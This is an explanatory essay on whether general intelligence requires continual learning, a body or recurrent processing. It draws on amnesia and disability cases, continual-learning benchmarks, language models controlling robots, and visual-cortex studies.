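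Amii reports that the researchers think human-level AI would require solving this problem. The solution they propose is a few extra lines of software, not a biological feature. In a set of slides, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues write that better algorithms for continual learning "are not hard to find". In the Sequoia interview, Sutton calls even catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

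The slides dismiss storing and replaying old data as an admission that standard deep learning doesn't work for continual learning. But the hippocampus appears to use replay, so if replay is a workaround, brains seem to rely on it too. It is also unclear how much the ImageNet result applies to language models, which are much larger and usually train on a mixture of data rather than on thousands of unrelated tasks in sequence.

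### What H.M. could and could not do

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. until he died in 2008, is the closest example of human intelligence without new lasting memories. Surgery removed much of his hippocampus in 1953. In 1955 he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly above his score before the operation, but only 67 on a memory test with an average of 100.

Molaison also kept his working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind at once. He once remembered the number 584 for about 15 minutes by constantly rehearsing a scheme for its digits. Shortly afterwards, he had forgotten both the number and that he had tried to remember it.

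He could also still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror, which is hard at first. Over three days he became good at it, though he did not remember having done it before.

Molaison got better at tracing a star in a mirror, which shows that parts of his brain were still changing. He is therefore not an example of intelligence with fixed connections, and his case does not show that general intelligence can do without continual plasticity. He also had 27 years of ordinary learning before his operation, much as a language model is trained before it is used.

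An intelligence test takes an hour or two and relies largely on existing knowledge and working memory, so it cannot show whether someone could master a new profession. Molaison could not live alone. After six months in a later job mounting cigarette lighters on display cards, he could not describe the work.

Molaison's case is therefore good evidence that reasoning from moment to moment does not depend on forming new conscious memories, but we can infer little from it about AGI if AGI must learn the full range of cognitive work as well as do it.

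Children with similar damage show that people can acquire general knowledge without remembering events. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, but all three attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and acquired a near-normal knowledge of facts. This suggests that a slow learning system can do a lot without the fast one. It does not show that an intelligent system can do without both, since the children's cortex presumably kept changing.

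Practice improved Molaison's skills, but he kept no record of events. A language model with a notebook is in almost the reverse condition, because it can keep a perfect written record but its skills do not change through practice alone. Patel chose the example of playing the saxophone because written notes convey that sort of skill badly.

### Learning without changing the weights

The first substitute for changing a model's weights is its context, which it can learn from as it works. After Patel rewrites a few of a model's paragraphs, the model makes better suggestions, but only until the session ends.

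In *Position*, a paper from a seminar on continual learning, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that learning in context can generalise better than weight updates from a handful of examples. In-context learning takes more computation as the text grows, however, and models use very long texts less well. Someone who listens to speech for eight hours a day at 150 words a minute hears 72,000 words a day. At two tokens a word, this would fill a million-token context in about seven working days.

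A system can get around the limit with external memory, by writing notes to a file or database and retrieving the relevant ones later. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because a model sees too little data in a day to train on effectively.

Notes are limited by what someone decides to write down. Patel describes a coding tool that periodically condensed its session into a summary. It often undid improvements that had taken real effort, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

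The third substitute is periodic retraining. Developers collect new data, train an updated model and release it to everyone. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls this slow and expensive because developers have to retrain the model on both the new material and everything it already learned. The replay experiment, however, suggests that a small sample of the old material can be enough. Replying to Patel, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* expects developers to retrain more often, adding a short training run every week and eventually every day, partly on data from the model's own work.

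Periodic retraining changes the system's connections, so it provides a slow, centralised form of continual plasticity. However, it does not adapt the system to individual users. A model used by one law firm does not learn that firm's habits from a general update, unless the firm pays for its own version. But a central update gives every copy of the model a new skill at once, which no human profession can do for its members.

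Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining these methods in a way that resembles the brain's complementary learning systems. A long-term memory outside the model would store experiences immediately. Occasionally, the system would replay them and distil what they have in common into the weights, then compress or discard what it no longer needs. If it works, this design would meet the need Sutton describes, but most of it is still a plan.

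### Eight methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests which of these approaches works for which kind of change by giving eight methods the same series of tasks. Most of the tests start from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

They measured forgetting with a score called backward transfer. If R(i, k) is the model's accuracy on task k after training on task i, and there are K tasks, the score is

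BWT = [the sum of R(K, k) − R(k, k) for k = 1 to K − 1] / (K − 1).

Suppose a model trains on three tasks in turn. Its accuracy on task one is 0.80 just after it learns that task and 0.60 after it has learned all three. Its accuracy on task two falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The score is ((0.60 − 0.80) + (0.70 − 0.75)) / 2 = −0.125, so accuracy on the first two tasks fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points. The formula omits task three because no training follows it.

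The eight methods form four families:

| Family | Methods | What the method changes | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA, ACE | The model's written instructions, or a playbook of advice | Quick gains on the current task | Later tasks and future years |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights | New subjects (SDFT) | Changed facts |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights | Changed facts | Noisy rewards (GRPO) |
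| Compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small add-on, or weights that reset after each input | Leaving old abilities alone | Learning anything new |

SFT trains the model directly on correct answers. SDFT does the same, but also pulls the model towards the behaviour of its previous version. GRPO rewards correct answers, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones.

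The first kind of change was a new subject. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

The second was a change in the facts. The researchers collected facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and others that stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Only GRPO learned some new facts without losing unchanged ones.

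The researchers later repeated this test with cleaner data, because many of the Wikipedia edits had only changed formatting. Most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared, and SFT and SDFT neither taught the model the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO still did best, but both reached only about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's starting point. Changing the weights worked, but not well. A model that could look up the current Wikipedia page would presumably have done much better, but none of the eight methods allowed that.

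The third was slow drift. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while the two prompting methods and GRPO got worse on them. But each year's test had only 50 reports, so guessing by coin toss would score 62% or better about 6% of the time.

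The fourth was change that the model itself had caused. In a copy of Gmail, for example, the model had to create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. Without training, the 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain of three steps or more. After supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, it succeeded on 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. An ACE playbook raised a larger, 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

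The researchers conclude that prompting alone is not enough in most of these settings and that some changes require updating the model's weights. Their results support this for small models, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence. The researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and acknowledge that larger or reasoning models might behave differently. GEPA also kept only one evolving set of instructions, which is probably why advice about biology displaced advice about finance. A system could store both and retrieve whichever it needed.

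### Notes that survive the session

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a system of that kind. All three work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, the product used in the test. The AI agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times, and its weights never changed. After each attempt, it could write a short rule into a shared memory and search that memory during later attempts. The comparison agent could search about 700 policy documents but had no memory of earlier attempts.

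An agent using the open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the comparison agent when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. It succeeded 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better when it read the memory the other had built.

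The agent faced the same 97 requests each time, though, and the correction contained the answer to a request it would see again. The gains therefore show that the agent can store, find and use a lesson, but not that it became better at banking requests it had never seen. The feedback was also always right, which it would not be in a real bank. Even with corrections, Mistral Large never solved 62 of the 84 requests that the comparison agent had failed every time.

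An AGI that must learn new work has to retain what it learns. Notes and context can do much of this for facts, preferences and procedures that someone can write down. For skills that are hard to describe, such as an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy, changing the weights looks like the most practical method known, and it may turn out to be the only practical one. Neither kind of learning requires the changes to happen in synapses or to happen continuously.

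### Do any deployed models learn in use?

No leading developer appears to have released a frontier model whose weights change as people use it. Tablan and colleagues describe fixed weights with only infrequent updates as the norm, and according to Transformer, models capable of continual learning have been far smaller than anything a company would release to consumers.

Some narrower products come closer. In 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor said that several times a day they retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accepted. All users share the updated model.

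The lack of such updates in frontier models is only weak evidence that the updates are infeasible. Tablan and colleagues write that updating a deployed model requires training infrastructure, risks forgetting, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety testing each time. A company that let every customer's copy change separately would have to check millions of different models instead of one, so it might keep the weights fixed even if it knew how to update them.

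## Does general intelligence need a body?

Many researchers think that general intelligence depends on a loop between a body and its surroundings. Saxophone players, for example, learn by moving and hearing the result, which is partly why written notes are a poor way to teach the instrument. Participants in the August 2025 NeuroAI workshop made the most direct recent claim, hypothesising that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. In the workshop's report, Fellous and colleagues argue partly from the known cases of intelligence, which are a poor guide to the possible ones. They add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own.

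How much the hypothesis rules out depends on what counts as a body. The workshop's definition allows simulated bodies, so a video game character might qualify, but it also requires physical limits and an identity that persists over time.

A language model working as a coding agent runs a command, reads the error message, changes the program and tries again, sometimes for hours. It senses and acts in a loop, but it has no limbs and its surroundings are files. If that loop is enough, existing systems already meet the embodiment requirement, so it is no obstacle to AGI. If it isn't enough, defenders of the requirement have to explain what gravity and limbs add that a computer's responses do not.

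Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) ask for more. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, they list embodiment among four things that language models need to reach human-level intelligence, and they include in it the capacity to feel sensations. They think this capacity gives an agent a kind of autonomy, but nobody knows how to test whether a machine has it. They also stress that their principles do not depend on any particular algorithm, so their claim is one of functional necessity. The workshop's claim is too, because a simulated body would satisfy it.

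### The arguments for a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic case that general intelligence needs a body. The AI programs of the time stored facts and rules as symbols. Dreyfus argued that no list of rules could capture everyday skill, because every rule has exceptions, and recognising an exception would take another rule. For example, a driver stays two seconds behind the car in front, but not in a traffic jam, on ice, or when that car starts to reverse. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies' needs and habits make some things stand out as relevant before they deliberate. A thirsty person, for instance, sees a cup as something to pick up.

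Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from rules, which never acquired common sense. Neural networks don't need explicit rules, so in 1988 he and his brother Stuart extended the argument, claiming that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs, our emotions and a body like ours. Language models have made this claim much less plausible. To work out what "it" means in "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a reader needs some sense of how objects fit inside one another. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as a test of common sense, and by 2020 language models were getting about nine in ten right.

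In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from evolution that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple for a creature that can already do both. Life took more than three billion years to produce insects, but only a few million to get from apes to people who reason and talk. Brooks's robots had separate layers of control for avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading towards distant places. Each layer responded directly to the sensors, without a central model of the world. One robot, Herbert, roamed the offices of MIT collecting empty drink cans.

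That same year, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected that much human thought concerns absent things that a robot can't sense, such as next week's meeting. AI has also developed in almost the opposite order to the one Brooks recommended. Language models were proving research theorems before they could do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Brooks was right that moving is harder than it looks, but reasoning evidently doesn't have to be built on it.

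The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols get their meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad's solution was to ground some words in the senses and define others in terms of them. A child who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise the first zebra she sees.

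Only a small part of a vocabulary needs this kind of grounding. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues analysed dictionaries as networks, linking each word to the words it helps to define. About 1% of the words were enough to define all the others.

Text can also supply more than definitions. Suppose someone has a table of the distances between a hundred unnamed cities. She can draw an accurate map from the table alone, although she can't tell which way is north or which dot is Paris. If she then learns the true positions of three cities that are not in a line, she can place all the others. Text gives a language model something like this table, because the way people use words reflects how the things they describe are related. Similarly, *Language writ large*, a 2025 dialogue with ChatGPT about grounding, attributes some of the model's apparent depth to constraints inherent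 in human language at a large scale.

Captioned photographs can provide the fixed points without requiring a body. Grounded cognition, the research programme that studies how concepts get their meaning from experience, does not require a body for every concept either. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, regularities in the environment, such as the constant downward pull of gravity, can also ground concepts.

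Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who doubts that models trained only on text can reach human-level intelligence, argues from the amount of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone. That is about as much as the text used to train a very large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun thinks that this experience teaches children how the world behaves, which is why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without training. In 2022 LeCun proposed a design in which a machine learns a model of the world by predicting what will happen next. It predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel, and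 it chooses actions by working out their likely consequences.

Much of this learning could come from watching. In 2025 LeCun's team at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories that had contributed no training data. The system needed very little experience of action after training on video, so LeCun's argument supports learning from perception more than it supports having a body.

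### Acquiring concepts, using them and acting

These arguments often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- A system needs a body to acquire concepts such as "heavy" or "red".
- A system needs a body to keep using concepts it already has.
- A system needs a body to act in the world.

The claim that physical action requires a body is nearly true by definition, since moving a plate requires something that can move it. But a rented robot arm would be enough, so the claim explains little about where intelligence comes from.

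The claim about continued use has some support from brain imaging. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues found that reading words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the motor cortex at or near those that move the tongue, fingers and feet. This activity could be part of understanding the words or a side effect of it. Brain imaging cannot distinguish between these explanations, but studying people with unusual bodies can help. If understanding "kick" consists partly of simulating a kick, a person who cannot move should understand it less well.

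The claim about acquisition matters most for AGI. It implies that people born without a sense or a limb should have gaps in the concepts that depend on it.

### People who have never seen or never walked

Research suggests that people born blind know a lot about colour, although the philosopher John Locke assumed in the seventeenth century that they could not have the idea of a colour. In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours are. People blind from birth who heard only the colour names judged the similarities somewhat as sighted people do. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults also understand how colour works. They knew that two lemons are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and could explain why.

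Blind people's knowledge of appearance does have gaps. In 2019 Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny tested 20 adults born blind on the appearance of animals. They largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and texture, but much less about colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people often infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works poorly for colour but well for shape, since a creature that resembles a bird in other ways probably has wings.

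These findings also weaken LeCun's calculation. A child born blind receives none of the 10¹⁴ bytes that a sighted child takes in through the eyes, yet can become a lawyer or a mathematician. LeCun could reply that touch and hearing also carry plenty of data, but if a child can do without the largest stream, the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a mind needs.

People with severe lifelong paralysis provide similar evidence about movement. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and many people with it never walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease. On average they were at least as intelligent as their healthy siblings and other children, and the adolescents did especially well on verbal tests. Evidence about the most severe form is more limited, and it is harder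 to interpret because breathing problems can also harm a baby's brain.

People born without hands can understand what hands do. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza ran eight experiments with people whose arms were missing or severely shortened from birth. These participants recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand movements about as well as everyone else, though they had never made those movements and presumably could not simulate them. So the motor activity that Hauk found is probably not essential to understanding actions.

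Adults who lose almost all movement can also keep thinking. After a stroke in 1995, the journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a book by blinking one eyelid to choose each letter. In 2022 researchers reported on a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer reliably control his eyes. Electrodes in his brain let him spell out sentences at about one letter a minute, and he used them to ask for soup and send messages to his son. So people do not seem to need a body that can move to keep using concepts.

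The hardest case for Dreyfus was a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. Nearly all she knew came from people reading to her. Sacks found her exceptionally intelligent and well read. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited her as evidence that a mind can acquire common sense with very little use of a body. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings, a body with an inside and an outside, and the experience of other people moving her around.

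Dreyfus's reply is fair. The people in all these cases could hear or feel, most could move something, and all of them grew up among people who talked to them. Their brains also developed from genes that evolved in animals with bodies. Nobody has grown up with no senses and no movement, and if someone had, we would have no way to communicate with them. The human cases are strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't require any particular sense or limb, but only weak evidence that it can develop without any of them.

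This pattern makes sense if different senses can provide the same information. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, describe the robot Darwin X, which navigated with a camera, whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder. Its behaviour stayed stable even when the researchers disabled one or more of these senses.

There is better evidence that animals need to act to learn how to act. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the carousel round, and the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight as normal kittens do. The passengers did not put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and they did not avoid a drop, though they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely.

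### What language models learn about the senses

Early language models learned from language alone, which no human has done. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this as the models' value to psychology, because comparing them with people helps separate what we learn from words from what we learn through the senses.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made this comparison for about 4,442 words. Thousands of people had already rated the words on 18 scales. Some scales were about feelings or mental images, such as how arousing a word is, and others were about the senses or parts of the body, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or with the torso. The researchers gave four models the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and Google's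 PaLM had been trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on text and images.

They then checked whether each model's ratings matched a person's less closely than two people's ratings match each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model matched less closely.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7 scales) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
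| Sensory (6 scales) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models came closest to people on the scales that have least to do with the body. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains. In an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues' *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings on the visual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. On the foot and leg scale, the correlations were 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5.

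Xu and colleagues conclude that a considerable amount of sensory and motor experience appears essential for human-like concepts. Their results support this less strongly than they first appear to. Gemini also trained on images but matched people on none of the sensory scales, while GPT-4 matched them on touch and taste, senses it has never had. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, so its gains may come partly from being a stronger model. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' poor results on the motor scales: people seldom write about which muscles they use, or motor concepts depend more on having a body. If the first is right, better data would help even without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which models improved substantially at these ratings after further training on some of the human ratings.

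Newer models have narrowed the gap with people in ratings, but not in the kinds of association they give to words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 language models on abstract words. In one experiment, they asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. The models produced more word associations than people did and fewer feelings. Across the kinds of association given to each word, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. Training on images did not close the gap.

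The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly 751 nouns related to things like colour, taste or morality. The best reached 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. Models therefore seem to have much of the information about how people experience these concepts, but don't use it in the same way when they write freely.

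Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may need new training techniques or designs. That may be right if the goal is a model that thinks like a person, but their results are poor evidence about AGI. Stronger models did not list associations in a more human way, so something else made them better at cognitive work. Qiu (2025) emphasises the similarities between models and people, and reports that human-like conceptual structure can emerge from predicting language, without any contact with the real world.

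*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a useful standard: if models with and without grounding show no measurable difference, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters. The ratings do show differences, but mainly in how people describe their experience. For AGI, the differences that matter are in what a system can do, and robots are the most demanding test of those.

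### Language models in control of robots

A body can do work that a brain would otherwise have to do. Krichmar and Hwu describe a robot footballer on wheels that was too slow to catch a pass. Its designers fixed a hoop of plastic tubing around it at the right height to trap the ball while the robot's sensors caught up. They also compare Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controls its walking closely, with a walking machine from Cornell University that lets its legs swing under gravity. For each unit of weight and distance, Asimo used 3.23 units of energy and the Cornell machine 0.20, the same as a person. This is good evidence that physical work takes much less energy with a suitable body, but it doesn't show that the controller must have developed with that body.

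Language models allow a direct test, because they learn mostly from text and images and can then be given control of a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports such tests at Anthropic. When models directly controlled a simulated robot arm's movements, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, and none ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. They did much better when they gave high-level instructions to a separate network already trained to control movement.

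Part of the problem was that the models were too slow to control the legs in real time. That would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one every two seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked. A person's spinal cord makes many quick adjustments to the legs without involving the brain, so leaving fast reflexes to a separate system is not a sign that a slow planner is unintelligent.

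Results improved quickly over the following months. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, and started each one afresh from a copy of its notes.

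OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. LeCun's ten-year-old would still do much better at these chores.

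Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones, but the trend is similar. The Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier AI systems had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models now rank first and second on its index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Most of the real-robot tasks it tracks remain unsolved.

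Feedback from the body helps a system once it is acting. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes tests of this in a simulated robot contest. When researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. In a smaller test with four layouts of a block-sorting task, the model solved all four with a record of its earlier moves but only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

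These results count against the claim that a system must acquire its concepts through a body. After five practice sessions, a model that had never lived in a house could turn a request to add two numbers on an abacus into the right finger movements. Some of the newest models may have practised with simulated robots, since developers do not publish everything they train on. But Berman and colleagues describe their system as a chat model with no robotics training, and it could sometimes pick a plate off a counter and put it on a stove. The failures with dishes and laundry are consistent with Held and Hein's finding that kittens need practice at moving to develop skilled movement.

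### Borrowed experience

Defenders of embodiment reasonably reply that text models still depend on bodies, because people with bodies wrote the text. People could write that stoves are hot, for example, because someone had felt the heat. On this view, language models rely on the results of human embodiment, and their success shows how much bodies contribute. Xu and colleagues mention a related idea, that language can act as a "surrogate 'body'" for a model.

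The reply is correct about where the knowledge came from, but it changes the claim. The original claim was that no system can be generally intelligent without a body of its own, and a generally intelligent model that had learned everything from records would refute it. The reply supports only the weaker claim that someone with a body had to gather the information first. Surveyors had to walk the land before anyone could draw an accurate map of it, but a driver can use the map without walking the land again. Billions of people have already met this weaker requirement, so it is no longer an obstacle to AGI.

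People also learn most of what they know from others. Hardly anyone has seen a virus or visited Antarctica, and blind people learn about colour largely from the sighted. Dreyfus would say that a person can build on her own sensations, so she can understand a virus as something like a tiny seed. A model trained only on text has no sensations to build on. The evidence so far suggests that this difference mostly affects how a model describes experience and how well it handles objects, and has much less effect on how well it reasons.

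Models can only borrow what people have recorded, which is probably one reason they are worse at laundry than at mathematics. People write a lot about theorems but very little about how hard to grip a wet sock. Video and recordings from robots can fill some of this gap, as they did for V-JEPA 2.

A learner with a body can also choose what to find out. Krichmar and Hwu describe a robot that could not tell a small block from a table of the same colour. It moved its hand until it happened to hit the block, and the block's movement showed where its edges were. Records of other people's experiments contain many such results, but not the result of the experiment a learner needs next.

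To gain new knowledge, an intelligent system needs some way to act on the world and observe what happens, but it doesn't need limbs. A chemist can run an experiment by sending instructions to a technician and reading the measurements, and a model can do the same with a technician or an automated laboratory. How much this access to the world matters depends on the work. A mathematician can go for years without new observations, a drug developer needs the results of trials, and a nurse needs to see and touch the patient every few minutes.

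## Does general intelligence need recurrence?

Recurrence is a loop in a system's processing. Neuroscientists who think intelligence needs recurrence start from the brain, which has such loops throughout. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) revives a long tradition in neuroscience that treats intelligence as a property of the whole brain and holds that it requires feedback. Wack sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) by how each kind of brain generates and spreads feedback signals. All four groups are mammals and presumably inherited their feedback connections from a common ancestor, so comparing them cannot show what a mind without feedback would lack.

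Computer scientists have a stronger argument for recurrence. Some problems seem to need many sequential steps, but a network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of them.

### Three kinds of loop

When a monkey looks at a dog, signals run from its eyes to an area at the back of the brain called V1, then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The pattern of activity in IT cortex indicates which object the monkey is seeing. If signals travelled only in this direction, the system would be feedforward.

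Lateral connections link neurons in the same area, so V4's activity at one moment influences its activity at the next. Top-down connections run from a later area to an earlier one, such as from IT back to V4. The brain has a great many of both. In a looser kind of loop, a system's finished output comes back to it as input, as when someone doing long division writes down a remainder and then reads it.

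A transformer has no lateral or top-down connections within a single pass, but it has a looser kind of loop, because the tokens it generates become input to later passes. Much of the disagreement over whether language models are recurrent is about whether that loop counts as recurrence.

### Unrolling a loop

Any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward equivalent. Suppose an area of the brain receives a constant input x and has an activity pattern h, which it updates at each step:

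h₁ = f(Wh₀ + Ux), h₂ = f(Wh₁ + Ux), h₃ = f(Wh₂ + Ux).

W holds the weights of the lateral connections, U holds the weights on the input, and f is a simple function applied to each neuron. An engineer could build three layers instead of running one area three times, giving each layer its own copy of W and U and connecting the input to all of them. The third layer would then produce exactly h₃. In general, a recurrent network run for T steps gives the same result as a feedforward network with T layers that all have the same weights.

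An unrolled network takes up much more space than the recurrent network it replaces. An area of 1,000 fully interconnected neurons has a million lateral connections, which it reuses at every step. Unrolling 100 steps takes 100 layers and 100 million connections. The unrolled network is no faster, because each layer needs the output of the one before it. The designer must also choose the number of steps in advance, whereas a recurrent network can keep running.

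van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, use this to turn the usual conclusion round. People often infer from unrolling that recurrence adds nothing new. But a feedforward network is just a recurrent network whose loop connections all have a weight of zero, and many recurrent networks would be impossibly large if unrolled. A brain has to fit inside a skull, so it cannot swap its loops for layers.

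They give several further reasons for a visual system to be recurrent. A recurrent system can spend more time on hard images, and it can start with a rough guess and refine it. It can use expectations from elsewhere in the brain, such as expecting to see one's mother after ringing her doorbell. It can also combine what it sees now with a prediction based on what it saw a moment ago, without a limit on how far back its memory reaches.

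Courtney Spoerer and colleagues built a recurrent image classifier that stopped when it was confident enough, so it finished quickly on easy images and ran longer on hard ones. When they adjusted its confidence threshold to match the accuracy of each of three feedforward networks, it used about as much computation on average as that network did. One recurrent network could therefore replace all three, but without saving computation.

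These are good reasons for an animal to have recurrence, and some of them apply to a smartphone, but a data centre has far more room for extra layers. The arguments therefore support the claim that brains need recurrence in practice, but they support it for machines only where unrolling would take too many resources.

### Recurrence in the visual cortex

The best evidence that brains depend on recurrence comes from images that are easy for primates and hard for feedforward networks. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, tested monkeys, people and AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The monkeys and people saw each image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. The researchers picked out 266 "challenge" images, on which monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control"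 images, on which the two did about equally well.

They then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. Every ten milliseconds, they tried to read the object's identity from the combined activity, noting when this became as accurate as the monkeys' own choices. It took a median of 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the challenge images. The IT cortex began responding to both kinds of image at the same time, so late arrival of the challenge images does not explain the delay. They use an estimate of about 10 to 15 milliseconds for each stage of the visual pathway, so the extra 30 milliseconds is long enough for two or three more rounds of processing.

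AlexNet's internal activity explained 44% of the variation in the IT cortex's early responses, but less than 20% of the variation in its later ones. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers explained more of the later responses and failed on fewer images. So did CORnet, a much shallower network with recurrent connections. Kar and colleagues suggest that extra layers and recurrence perform equivalent computations, as we would expect from unrolling.

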